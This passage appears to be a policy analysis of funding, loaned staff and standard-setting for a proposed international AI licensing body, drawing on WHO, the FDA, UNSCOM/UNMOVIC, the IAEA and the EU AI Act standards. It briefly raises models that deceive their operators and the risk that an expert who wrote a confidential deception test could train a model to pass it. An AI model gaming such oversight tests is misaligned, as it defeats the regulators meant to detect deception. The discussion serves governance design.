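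The plan to raise WHO's dues to half of its base budget has survived, but that target is now hard to reach. WHO drafted the new dues on what it calls a "78% model", which appears to leave the American share of 22 percent unassigned. If so, dues for 2026–27 come to about $1.07 billion, or a quarter of the base budget. Two more increases of 20 percent would raise that share to only 37 percent by 2030–31 if the budget stayed the same size. Reaching half would take two increases of about 40 percent. Many members do not pay their present dues on time. Sassmannshausen puts the collection rate at 70 percent, with more than $184 million unpaid for 2025.

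WHO also depends more on China now that the United States has left. China owes about 20 percent of dues on the UN scale, or roughly a quarter of the total without the US share. It is now the biggest payer of dues but gave little voluntary money in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). Dues seem to withstand austerity better than voluntary contributions do. Germany's draft budget for 2027 cuts money for global health while its WHO dues rise slightly, according to Sassmannshausen's *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding, But Policymakers Push Back* (2026).

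### UNESCO and the IAEA

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had a similar shock in 2011, when its members admitted Palestine. American laws from the 1990s forbid payments to a UN agency that does so, and the United States, which owed 22 percent of the dues, stopped paying at once. UNESCO froze hiring and cut programmes, but its members did not reverse their decision. The effect on other agencies may have been greater, because Palestinian leaders shelved plans to apply to them after the UN Secretary-General warned of the consequences.

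The United States lost its vote at UNESCO in 2013, left at the end of 2018 and returned in 2023, promising to pay arrears of more than $600 million. It is due to leave again at the end of December 2026. UNESCO has had time to find other donors, and by 2025 the American share of its total budget was about 8 percent. It is therefore better prepared for an American withdrawal than WHO was, though some of the new money is voluntary and it comes with its own conditions.

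The IAEA funds some tasks mainly from members' dues and others mainly from voluntary contributions. Dues finance a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year, of which the United States pays about a quarter. Inspections are the largest item in that budget. Voluntary contributions support most work on nuclear security, and a separate voluntary fund helps poorer members use nuclear technology in medicine and farming. Paying for routine inspections from dues protects them from donors who might prefer to pay for inspections of their enemies. But the separation is incomplete. The IAEA at first relied on voluntary contributions to cover the cost of monitoring the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which it put at €9.2 million a year. Developing countries also complain that the work they value most depends on voluntary contributions.

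### What earmarking changes

WHO's funding is uneven. In March 2025 it had 111 percent of the planned money for access to good health services, but only 50 percent for preparing countries for emergencies and 44 percent for protecting people from ruinous medical bills. WHO says it cannot move earmarked money to underfunded work. In 2021 its Director-General warned that dependence on voluntary money threatened the impartiality of WHO's standards (quoted in People's Health Movement, *EB156 Item 23.1 Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025*).

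The Gates Foundation gave WHO $5.5 billion between 2000 and 2024, and more than half of it went to vaccines and polio, according to a study that the BMJ Group summarises. CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues* reports that the researchers blame member states as well as donors, because governments have not provided enough flexible money. WHO's members had made polio eradication a goal, and the foundation might have given much less without conditions on how the money was spent, so the figures don't prove that it diverted WHO from its own plans.

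*Trust funds as a lever of influence at international development organizations* (Reinsberg, 2017) draws on 75 interviews at the World Bank, mostly about funds that donors had set up there for particular purposes. Medium-sized donors were the keenest to use these funds for influence. Nordic governments, for example, used one to promote human rights, while the United States had other ways to press its views. Bank staff worried most about donors' influence on research. One board member said that such funds paid for half of the Bank's knowledge products, and some donors wanted to approve reports or comment on results before publication.

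Several senior staff told Reinsberg that donors did not interfere once a fund was running, but staff closer to the projects disagreed. One manager said that a selection committee would be more likely to favour a Ugandan project over a Panamanian one if the donors knew Uganda better. Reinsberg calls this "anticipatory obedience". But everyone he interviewed agreed that donors could not use a fund to bypass the Bank's operating rules. The interviews took place in 2013 and record what staff perceived, but people inside an organisation are more likely to notice this sort of influence than anyone reading its accounts.

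Statistical studies have found that donors' conditions on funding can harm an organization's work. *Earmarked funding and the control-performance trade-off in international development organizations* (2023) used data on the costs and performance of World Bank projects and concluded that the extra reporting donors demand raises the cost of supervision and weakens projects. *Issue congruence in international organizations* (Heinzel, Reinsberg and Zaccaria, 2024) compared the Bank's spending with 269 surveys of local officials and other interested groups in 114 countries. It argues that spending matches local priorities less closely when donors restrict it. The UN refugee agency, by contrast, served its global mandate fairly consistently between 1967 and 2016, although donors' interests did affect where it spent money.

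Earmarking, then, influences which work gets done more than it influences written rules. If donors to a licensing body paid generously for tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons, but not for tests of whether it deceives its operators, the body could apply the same criteria to every applicant and still fail to detect deceptive models.

### Fees from the companies being licensed

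A body short of government money will be tempted to charge the companies it licenses, which can easily afford to pay. The WHO Foundation, which opened in 2020 to attract new donors to WHO, has already raised concern among academics and campaigners about commercial donors with conflicts of interest (Maani, Adrion and Collin, 2025, *Who funds the WHO Foundation?*).

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged companies for reviewing new drugs since 1992. Fees made up 46 percent of its total budget in 2022 and 66 percent of its budget for human drugs, according to *FDA User Fees* (2023), by ASPE, the US health department's research office. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, reports that the fee for an application requiring clinical data was $4.3 million in 2025. The European Medicines Agency gets about nine tenths of its income from fees.

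Fees let the FDA hire more reviewers, and ASPE finds evidence that reviews became faster and patients got access to more new products. BioSpace's *Threat to FDA User Fees Program Could Set US Back 35 Years* reports that new cancer drugs reach American patients a median of 227 days before they reach Europeans. That comparison is weak evidence for fees, since the European agency depends on fees even more than the FDA does.

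The effect on independence is harder to measure. In return for the money, the FDA commits to deadlines for its reviews. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed their data. If the finding is right, companies gained something from the fee agreements without influencing any particular decision, because hurried reviewers were more likely to approve a drug that needed further study.

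The FDA says that fees supplement public money. A company pays when it applies, so the FDA does not earn more by approving the drug. The FDA also says that its talks with industry cover the review process and, in the words of its slides for a public meeting, involve "no discussion of policy". But the speed of a review and the number of reviewers affect how thorough it can be, so the line between process and policy is less clear than the FDA suggests.

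Congress must also renew the fees every five years. If it does not renew the present law before it expires on 30 September 2027, the FDA will lose its power to collect them, as the industry association BIO (2026) points out. The FDA therefore needs an agreement that companies will support before each renewal. The fees do not protect the FDA from politicians either, because by law it may collect them only while its public funding stays above a floor based on 1997 levels. A deep enough cut by Congress would stop the fees as well. The Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, argues that the agreements make the FDA more vulnerable.

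Critics of the FDA's industry fees have had trouble finding a replacement. The National Law Review notes that a US government health report accused the agency of "corporate capture" but did not propose a clear alternative way to fund it. Yale researchers quoted by RAPS want to keep the fees but reform them, because layoffs and proposed budget cuts have made the FDA more dependent on them.

An AI licensing body would depend more on each company's fees than the FDA does. One drug application brings in about 0.13 percent of the FDA's annual fee income, so the agency can offend any single applicant with little financial risk. If five to ten companies paid equal shares of an AI body's fees, each would supply between 10 and 20 percent. If a refusal led one of them to stop developing frontier models, the body would lose that income every year. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency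 funded mainly by fees, avoids this danger because a very large number of inventors and companies use its patent and trademark services.

Fees would have mixed effects on late entrants. A flat fee costs a small firm proportionately more, which is one reason Marty Makary, as FDA commissioner, said he wanted lower drug fees. But a body funded by fees would gain from more applicants, so it would have less reason to keep newcomers out. The greater danger is that it would be lenient towards the companies that already pay it.

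### Safeguards and their costs

The UN limits the largest member's share of its regular dues to 22 percent. Members lowered the limit from 25 percent in 2000, after the US Congress made paying US arrears conditional on a lower rate. The American businessman Ted Turner gave $34 million to cover the difference for the first year. A ceiling reduces the damage when a member leaves, but it shifts costs to everyone else, and it did not protect WHO from losing American gifts. The members of a licensing body could afford a lower ceiling. If the United States and China each paid 10 percent, the other members' combined share would rise from about 58 to 80 percent of dues, an increase of more than a third. In a budget of $100 million, that would be only $22 million between them.

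Multi-year assessments would commit members to several years of dues, even if they left early. This would be politically difficult, because most parliaments approve spending annually and dislike committing their successors. Enforcement is also doubtful. When the United States joined WHO in 1948, Congress accepted a duty to give a year's notice before leaving and to pay the dues for that year. The government gave notice in 2025 but did not pay. The World Bank's fund for the poorest countries uses a voluntary version, in which donors make pledges every three years. This keeps income steadier between rounds, but each round gives large donors a chance to bargain. Reinsberg notes that in the 1990s the United States used its contributions to the fund to influence the Bank's other lending.

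Donors to a pooled fund give voluntarily but do not choose how the organisation spends the money. WHO has one for the first response to health emergencies, but few governments give much to it. WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies (CFE)* lists about $10.6 million in contributions for 2025, 88 percent of it from Norway, Ireland and Canada. By May 2026 the fund held less than $20 million, against a target of $100 million. Banning earmarks would probably reduce donations further. Jankauskas and Patz argue that earmarking results from distrust among member states and donors, which new funding rules would not remove. A licensing body could refuse earmarked gifts for tests and inspections but accept them for training officials in poorer countries, where a donor's preferences do less harm.

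A reserve could temporarily replace the dues of a large funder that stops paying. To cover two years of dues from a member that pays 22 percent of the budget, a body would need to save 44 percent of a year's spending. This is feasible if members pay it in at the start, but they will be tempted to use it to avoid raising dues. An endowment could replace dues altogether. At a withdrawal rate of 4 percent, $100 million a year would require $2.5 billion. The Crop Trust, which helps finance seed banks, has an endowment, though a much smaller one. The founding donors of a licensing body could influence its design but could not later threaten to stop paying. The endowment's managers would have to avoid shares in AI and chip companies, because otherwise refusing a licence might reduce the endowment's value.

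An international levy on AI chips or computing power would charge sellers of advanced chips, or operators of large data centres, a small percentage whether or not anyone received a licence. A levy of 0.1 percent would raise $100 million from every $100 billion of chip sales. Nobody has tried this, and the nearest precedent is the international fund that compensates victims of oil spills from tankers. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year pay into the fund directly, in proportion to the quantity, so the money does not pass through national budgets.

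Chip buyers, including companies that never apply for a licence, would bear at least part of the levy through higher prices. The levy would be easy to collect because there are so few chipmakers, but a government that controlled one of them could also block it. The licensing body would have a conflict of interest, since restricting large training runs might reduce chip sales and therefore its own income. Members could largely remove this conflict by fixing the budget first and then adjusting the levy rate each year to meet it. They would still need to commit to covering any shortfall through dues, in case the United States forbade its chip companies to pay.

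## Staff on loan from governments

A licensing body that cannot afford to hire enough specialists can borrow them from governments. In a secondment, a government lends an employee to an international organisation for a limited period and often keeps paying their salary. The UN calls these people "gratis personnel", and the IAEA calls them "cost-free experts".

An AI licensing body would have good reasons to borrow staff from governments. Few people can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities or work out what a large cluster of chips is computing. Most of them work for AI companies or for the leading states, and the companies pay far more than the UN does. Sixty such specialists at $500,000 each would cost $30 million a year, half the dues of the $100 million body in the earlier example. A government that already employs such people could lend them for almost nothing.

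A loaned official will usually return to a government that decides their next promotion, so they may favour its companies or report home on what others are building. Loans also favour governments that can afford to pay someone to work elsewhere, so experts from poorer countries are less likely to get the posts.

### Free staff at the UN

UN peacekeeping grew quickly in the early 1990s. Member states approved new operations without funding enough posts to run them, and managers accepted loaned staff to fill the gap. On 31 October 1996 the UN had 442 loaned staff, not counting interns and other long-established kinds of loan, according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 50th Meeting* (1997). The peacekeeping department had 141, the weapons inspectorate for Iraq 112, and the war crimes tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda 87. About 80 percent of all staff provided free of charge came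 from developed countries, according to a UN press release (1997).

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, but it did not cover most loaned staff, because they remained employees of their governments. Many signed an agreement that imposed similar duties, but some signed nothing. The UN mostly accepted governments' nominees without checking their background or qualifications.

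Tanzania's delegate spoke against this system on behalf of the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, and China. He objected that a government needed money to take part, though he did not question the integrity of the loaned officials. Of 63 loaned posts at the tribunals, only one had gone to someone from the group's 132 members. He also complained that some loaned officials had later obtained UN jobs without the usual competition. Cuba accused certain governments of using loaned staff to infiltrate the UN and collect sensitive information. It pointed out that some governments had preferred to lend someone when the UN asked them for candidates for vacant staff posts. Those governments may have wanted to keep control of their people, or simply to get them back.

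The United States replied that serving officers had up-to-date skills that the UN lacked, and that normal recruitment would have taken too long. The European Union argued that the tribunals' prosecutors could not have achieved what they had without loaned investigators and lawyers. The American delegate cited as another advantage that loaned staff took their insight into the UN back to their governments. That may be harmless in peacekeeping, but an AI company would fear an inspector taking insight into its work back to a government.

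No single country dominated the United Nations' loaned staff in March 1997. The UN's *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997) lists 334 of them, excluding the Iraq inspectorate. Americans were the largest group with 37, or 11 percent, and there were 28 Dutch and 22 British nationals.

In September 1997 the General Assembly adopted resolution 51/243 without a vote. According to the UN's official summary, *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997), the resolution allowed the UN to accept the contested kind of loaned staff only for very specialised work that its own staff could not do, or as temporary help with new or expanded tasks. The UN could not seek them to save money, and it had to tell all members when it needed them. Loaned staff would have the same duties as regular staff. The Secretary-General had to phase out any loaned staff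 who fell outside these limits.

According to the United Nations' *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat* (1997), he warned that withdrawing many of them at once would "seriously jeopardize" the peacekeeping department's work. The figures below cover the year after the resolution and come from the United Nations' *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1998).

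| Office | Loaned staff, September 1997 | Loaned staff, September 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Peacekeeping | 133 | 100 |
| Yugoslavia tribunal | 52 | 14 |
| Rwanda tribunal | 8 | 12 |
| Humanitarian affairs | 84 | 2 |
| Others | 18 | 6 |
| Total | 295 | 134 |

The total fell by 55 percent, but about half of that drop came from the UN no longer counting some 80 members of an on-call disaster team, who continued to serve when needed. Without them, the number fell from about 215 to 134, or by 38 percent. The Yugoslavia tribunal's reduction was more substantial, although it hired some of the people who had been on loan to it. A UN rule barred loaned staff from taking UN posts for six months after their loan ended, but the Secretary-General approved 17 exceptions, nearly all for this tribunal.

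Loans have since become common again. During 2022 and 2023 the UN used 355 people in the restricted category, almost three times as many as in the previous two years, according to the United Nations' *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025). The report attributes the increase mainly to the need for specialised skills, such as dealing with improvised bombs. These people came from 86 countries, and nearly half were nationals of developing countries. A two-year count is not directly comparable with the one-day counts of the 1990s, but loaned staff clearly come from a wider range of countries now. Other UN agencies also borrow staff; the International Civil Aviation Organization, one of the usual models for an AI body, says it had 70 free staff and 652 regular staff at the end of 2024.

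### Inspectors in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) began looking for Iraq's chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles in 1991. Governments lent it almost all of its headquarters staff and inspectors and paid them, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by its successor, UNMOVIC. Borrowing staff let UNSCOM start quickly, with a team in Iraq within two months, and it later oversaw the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons. The phase-out under Resolution 51/243 did not end these loans, because the UN counted UNSCOM's staff in an exempt category.

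Iraq accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States and barred its American employees, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iraq weapons inspections*. The Washington Post supported the accusation in March 1999, when it reported, citing US government employees and documents, that American agents had used UNSCOM's teams and equipment for three years to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without UNSCOM's knowledge. The spying gave Iraq a better excuse for obstructing the inspectors, but it doesn't explain all of Iraq's behaviour, because the obstruction began long before these reports.

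The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which employed its own staff. It gave headquarters staff long-term contracts and hired inspectors from a roster on short-term ones. Trevor Findlay writes in the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back* that the change was partly meant to keep national intelligence agents out of the inspection teams. UNMOVIC also took over most of the training from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, promised that intelligence would go only from governments to UNMOVIC. UNMOVIC could afford these changes because a share of Iraq's oil revenue paid for them, as its *Basic facts* notes.

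Between late 2002 and March 2003, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in 111 days, and Iraq did not keep it out of any site. It found no hidden weapons of mass destruction or factories for making them, although the United States and Britain insisted that Iraq had them. After the invasion, an American-led survey team searched for more than six times as long and did not overturn UNMOVIC's conclusions. This is strong evidence that an inspectorate can resist its most powerful member states. It is weaker evidence that the employment contracts explain this resistance, since UNMOVIC also had better equipment and stronger legal powers, and Iraq faced an imminent invasion.

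Without loaned staff, UNMOVIC had to recruit and train a workforce, and it had about three years to do so only because Iraq refused to admit it. An AI licensing body might not have that long. Governments that received nothing in return also had less reason to share intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* records allegations that governments withheld usable information from the inspectors. Findlay agrees that the United States failed to supply timely and reliable intelligence, but concludes that it had none to give. If he is right, UNMOVIC lost little, but an AI inspectorate could lose much more if a government knew where a hidden data centre was and didn't tell it.

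Employing its own inspectors did not protect UNMOVIC's leadership from pressure. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, argued that the resolution that founded UNMOVIC gave the Security Council a much larger role in managing it than the Council had with UNSCOM.

### The IAEA's cost-free experts

At the IAEA, loaned experts mainly help improve inspections. *Member States Support Programmes* lists 24 active programmes through which members give the agency's safeguards department money, equipment, access to laboratories and experts. The lenders have included the United States, Russia, China, Japan and Germany. *Enhancing capabilities for nuclear verification* says that the regular budget covers inspections, while the development of new techniques "depends heavily" on voluntary support. A loaned expert is therefore more likely to work on a measuring device than to judge whether a state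 has broken its obligations.

The IAEA's Statute forbids staff to take outside instructions or reveal industrial secrets. These rules also bind the cost-free experts whom governments lend to the Agency, because they count as staff. However, the Agency leaves these experts out of the geographical balance it tries to maintain, which covered 702 other posts in 1996. A lender could therefore place more of its nationals in the Agency than its share of regular posts would suggest. Lenders also gain expertise, and the IAEA advertises the programmes as a way for states to develop their own competence.

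An AI body could copy this division of labour, but designing tests for AI models is more sensitive than designing most nuclear instruments. An expert who wrote a confidential test for deception would know how to train a model to pass it. If that expert returned to a government laboratory that works with a developer, the developer could gain an advantage over other applicants.

### Whether nationality affects decisions

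The clearest numbers on whether officials favour their home countries come from the European Union's commissioners for agriculture, who controlled its largest fund. The economists Kai Gehring and Stephan Schneider found that when a country's national held the post, that country's share of the whole EU budget rose by about one percentage point, worth some €850 million a year. Commissioners are politicians with unusual freedom, though, and an inspector who applies written criteria has less room to do favours.

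Nationality can also influence who handles a case. Political scientist Richard Clark used data on the staff who represent the World Bank and the IMF in negotiations with members, and found that both organisations tend to assign people of favoured nationalities, professional backgrounds and gender to economically powerful countries. This makes the effect of nationality hard to measure, because if powerful countries receive better terms from officials of a certain nationality, the reason may be the countries' power.

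Lang (2024), in *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations*, avoided a similar problem with a method from research on judges. The study covers 835 IMF mission chiefs, the officials who lead talks with borrowers, between 1980 and 2016. Many worked on several countries, so the study could compare how different officials treated the same borrower. The researchers classified the ideological direction of 15,790 loan conditions by hand and found that the officials' own ideology significantly influenced the reforms the IMF demanded. Stephen Nelson's *Playing Favorites* (2014) likewise attributes bias in IMF lending largely to how closely the beliefs of IMF officials match those of policymakers in the borrowing country.

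Both studies show that career officials with a neutral employer can still have personal biases, though neither tests whether officials favour their home countries. An official who learned AI safety at one company might trust that company's methods more than a late entrant's, regardless of the official's nationality. A licensing body that replaced its loaned staff with employees from the same few laboratories would still have this problem.

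Loaned officials can also act independently, according to a 2008 study by Jarle Trondal, Caspar van den Berg and Semin Suvarierol, who surveyed and interviewed national officials on loan to the European Commission. The officials reported that their decisions depended mainly on their department and professional expertise, and much less on their home governments. Such self-reports may understate national bias. The study also found that the Commission's influence on the officials largely disappeared once they had left. This suggests that an inspector on loan to an AI body could do the job fairly and still become a risk after returning home.

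### What an AI inspector could take home

A nuclear inspector can learn a lot from visiting an enrichment plant, but the inspector's government would still have to build its own. A frontier model's weights are files, and anyone who copied them would have much of what the developer spent billions of dollars to create. Inspectors might also see the company's training methods or its models' unannounced abilities.

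An American company would therefore object to an inspector on loan from China, and a Chinese company to one from the United States. Rival governments would worry that an inspector from the company's own country might overlook a dangerous result. Excluding both leaves experts from third countries, relatively few of whom have the necessary skills. Their home countries may also have AI companies or depend on a leading state for chips.

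The American and Chinese inspectors in the MIRI draft would at least not claim to be neutral, so each government could prepare for the other's inspector. But a developer from a third country would have to show its code to both inspectors.

### Safeguards for loaned staff

The most useful safeguard is for the licensing body to directly employ everyone who decides on a licence or has access to weights. The body would then control their pay and promotion, and could dismiss them for a breach. It would need secure dues or an endowment to pay them, and it would also need to offer long careers. UNMOVIC's inspectors had UN contracts, but many would have needed another job within months.

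Restrictions on loaned staff returning to the government that sent them are harder to apply. The UN's six-month bar stopped loaned staff from joining the UN, whereas an AI body would need to stop its inspectors from taking secrets to a national AI programme or a company. It could pay its own employees to stay out of such work for two years after they leave. If ten left each year and continued to receive salaries of $500,000, this would cost $10 million a year. But a loaned official normally goes straight back to the lending government, and the body has no authority over what a government does with its own employee. This is a strong reason not to use loaned staff for the most sensitive work.

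Limits per nationality would prevent one leading state from filling a department, but they wouldn't prevent dependence on a group of rich states. A limit of 15 percent would have allowed all 37 Americans on the UN's 1997 list. A second limit, on the share of loaned staff in each unit, would have had more effect. The UN's budget advisers suggested one that year, but the European Union opposed it, partly because UNSCOM relied heavily on loaned staff. In September 1998 the peacekeeping department still had 100 loaned staff alongside 294 regular ones. If loaned staff had been limited to a tenth of the department, it could have kept only 32 of them.

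Mixed inspection teams make it harder for one person to hide a result or copy a file unnoticed, but they also increase the number of governments that might learn a secret. A team could reduce this risk by working at the company's site, on computers that the licensing body controls, and taking away only the test results.

Poorer states need paid places for their experts to take part. At the UN, donors have voluntarily funded few such places. In 1996 two governments sponsored four officers from three developing countries. In 2022 and 2023 governments financed 684 junior professionals at the UN, but only 27 (4 percent) came from a country other than the sponsor's. The Netherlands paid for 21 of the 27. Of the people who held these junior posts over the past ten years, 37 percent later moved into regular staff posts, and 88 percent of those who moved came from developed countries. A licensing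 body could pay for such places from dues and have the full membership, rather than donors, choose the candidates.

An access audit would record which files each inspector opened and which tests they ran, and a second person would have to approve any use of the weights. These measures would make a model hard to copy, but they could not stop an inspector from remembering a training method. The body should also own and check its equipment. According to the Washington Post, the American agents had used UNSCOM's equipment as well as its teams, and hiring every inspector on a UN contract would not have exposed a hidden receiver.

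A new body would probably still have to borrow some people in its first year or two. The Group of 77 wanted to keep loaned officials out of any post that involved decisions, according to its *G-77 seeks to phase out "gratis personnel" as soon as possible*. Under that rule, an AI body could use loaned staff to train regulators and develop tests that it intends to publish. Each loan should have an end date that managers cannot change by themselves. Of the 134 loaned staff still at the UN in September 1998, 55 had been there more than two years.

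## Companies in the bodies that write technical standards

A licence might require a developer to protect its model from theft, but officials cannot apply that requirement until someone decides which security measures, tests and records are enough. Lawmakers often leave these details to standards bodies, which are usually private organisations that write technical specifications. Many of the people who write the specifications work for companies that will have to follow them.

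In the European Union, a technical standard acquires legal force in stages. A law first sets a broad duty, such as managing the risks of an AI system. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then asks a European standards body to write the details. If the Commission approves the text, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then benefits from a "presumption of conformity" with the law, as the Commission explained to the European Ombudsman in February 2026. A company may use another method but must then prove that the method satisfies the legal duty, so most will follow the standard. The EU's highest court treats these standards as part of EU law, even though private organisations write them.

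An international licensing body could refer in its licensing criteria to standards from ISO and IEC, two private organisations in Geneva whose members are national standards bodies. It would then need fewer specialists, but companies could shape the criteria through those standards without a vote in the licensing body.

### How a company can influence an international standard

| Stage | What happens | What a company can do |
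|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or a committee proposes a standard. Two thirds of the participating countries that vote must agree, and usually at least five must supply experts. | Suggest the topic and an outline that suits its products |
| Working draft | Experts nominated by national bodies write the text under a convenor. | Supply the editor, or offer its internal policy as a first draft |
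| Committee draft | National bodies comment, and the committee looks for consensus. | Send the same comment through several countries |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote. The draft needs two thirds of the participating countries that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. | Argue for its position in each national committee it belongs to |
| Approval | National bodies vote yes or no on the final text, with the same thresholds. They can skip this vote if the enquiry draft needs no technical changes. | Try to block the text |

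Each country has one vote, which its national standards body casts. A company takes part by joining the national body, usually for a fee, and sitting on the committee that decides the country's position. A multinational can do this in every country where it has a branch. If 40 countries vote at the enquiry stage, eleven votes against a draft can stop it.

Drafting a standard offers more influence than voting on it, because most national bodies can only comment on a text that others have written. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in European standard-setting, says that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. The convenor decides when the group has reached consensus, which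 requires that no important party still opposes a major point but does not require unanimity. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people actually follow the work and at most five write the text.

### Who writes the standards for the EU's AI Act

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, set up a joint committee called JTC 21 in 2021, and it now writes standards for the AI Act. They do not publish a list of its experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee or whom others described as members, and added a few from sources such as conference profiles. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people:

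| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among them.

The count is incomplete. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, so the search found at most about 70 percent of them, and the researchers could not confirm every claim of membership. A consultant who sells advice on the AI Act also has more reason to advertise committee work than a civil servant does, although the researchers saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports membership online.

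CEN and CENELEC dispute that their committee, JTC 21, is closed. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes it as having the widest participation of any European work on AI standards. Their reply to the Ombudsman's inquiry cited the public enquiry on every draft and an inclusiveness newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The Commission added that a survey of the committee, launched in March 2025, had found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

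The survey results are hard to check because they are on a platform that outsiders cannot enter. Much of the disagreement between the two counts may be about whether consultants represent industry, which depends on who their clients are. People outside companies and consultancies made up 45 percent of the LinkedIn sample, but that share would have been 62 percent if the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent.

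Published membership lists of national committees are firmer evidence, and these committees matter more because they decide how countries vote. More than half of the British AI committee's 89 members came from industry, and only two came from civil society. In France, industry also had more than half of the seats, and civil society had 4 percent. The European organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups can take part in JTC 21 but cannot vote.

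The standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that JTC 21 missed its first deadline of April 2025 and a second four months later. Partly because of this, the EU passed a law in July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that postponed its rules for high-risk AI until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. So far only one standard, on quality management, gives a presumption of conformity. CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026, and the Commission published the reference on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The others were still in development that month.

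None of this work is specifically about frontier models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models and relied instead on a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, model developers discussed the code with its lead drafters at workshops that other interested groups did not attend.

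### What attendance proves

JTC 21 takes much of its material from SC 42, the AI committee that ISO and IEC run jointly. In late 2024, more than a third of the European standards in development were highly similar to international ones. Companies seem to be even more prominent in SC 42, although nobody has published a full count. Corporate Europe Observatory found that a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired the committee and that employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. Of seven international standards with a named editor, six had an editor from a company. The latest breakdown of ISO participants that the Observatory could find dates from 2004, long before SC 42 existed.

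Companies can attend the meetings and control the first draft of a standard and still not get their way. A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations should manage AI, and also became editor of the corresponding work in JTC 21. One participant in both committees recalled "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use the standard for the AI Act, but Europe did not adopt it. JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where European law required. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable because it deals with risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the same participant, the international standard's definition of risk would have let companies weigh profit against human rights.

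Companies may still have gained from the dispute, which held up work on quality management for more than a year. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that such delays were deliberate. The evidence for this is thin, and delay also hurt small firms that wanted to know what the law would require. But the postponement gave providers of high-risk systems 16 more months before the first of these rules apply, a benefit that doesn't appear in the final text of any standard.

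Companies also disagree with each other. *Standards development for the EU AI Act* (White and Larsson, 2025) describes standards as the product of conflict and compromise between interests that do not necessarily share a goal. A maker of medical devices may want a precise test that it can pass once, while a cloud company may prefer general advice. Some companies attend because they know things that nobody else does. A laboratory that has defended a model against real intruders can explain which protections failed, and a committee might write a useless standard without that knowledge.

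A researcher trying to separate expertise from control would need to know which changes each company proposed, which ones the committee accepted and the reasons it gave. Cases where a company's interest conflicted with the purpose of the law would be the most informative. JTC 21's minutes would help, but they are confidential. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points and all turned out to have the same line manager. If accurate, this account is better evidence of improper influence than a headcount, because the convenor would have mistaken one company's view for wide agreement.

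### Company employees in government seats: the International Maritime Organization

Unlike at ISO, governments write and adopt the rules at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. But they can appoint anyone to their delegations, including employees of shipping companies. *Corporate Capture of the International Maritime Organization* (2017), by InfluenceMap, a British nonprofit that tracks lobbying, found that 31 percent of the countries at a recent meeting of the IMO's environment committee had business interests in their delegations. The New York Times reported in 2021 that about one in four delegates at recent meetings came from industry.

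The anti-corruption group Transparency International reported in *Governance at the International Maritime Organisation* (2018) that Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and the Bahamas supplied 43.5 percent of IMO members' contributions. Their share was this large because dues depend mainly on the tonnage registered under a country's flag. Some of these countries have private companies run their ship registers. Transparency International objected that governments could appoint company employees without any rules on conflicts of interest.

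A delegation can fail to represent its country's interests. Rising seas threaten the Marshall Islands, but International Registries, an American company that runs the country's ship register, normally spoke for it at the IMO. When the foreign minister, Tony deBrum, travelled to London in 2015 to call for limits on shipping emissions, he had to insist on speaking for his own country. But a government can take its seat back, and the Marshall Islands later became one of the strongest advocates of a charge on ships' emissions.

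Industry did not get its way in October 2025 either, when the IMO was due to adopt a system of emission limits and charges. The International Chamber of Shipping, the main association of shipowners, supported the system, but the United States opposed it, and governments voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. In this case, a leading state had more influence than the industry's largest lobby.

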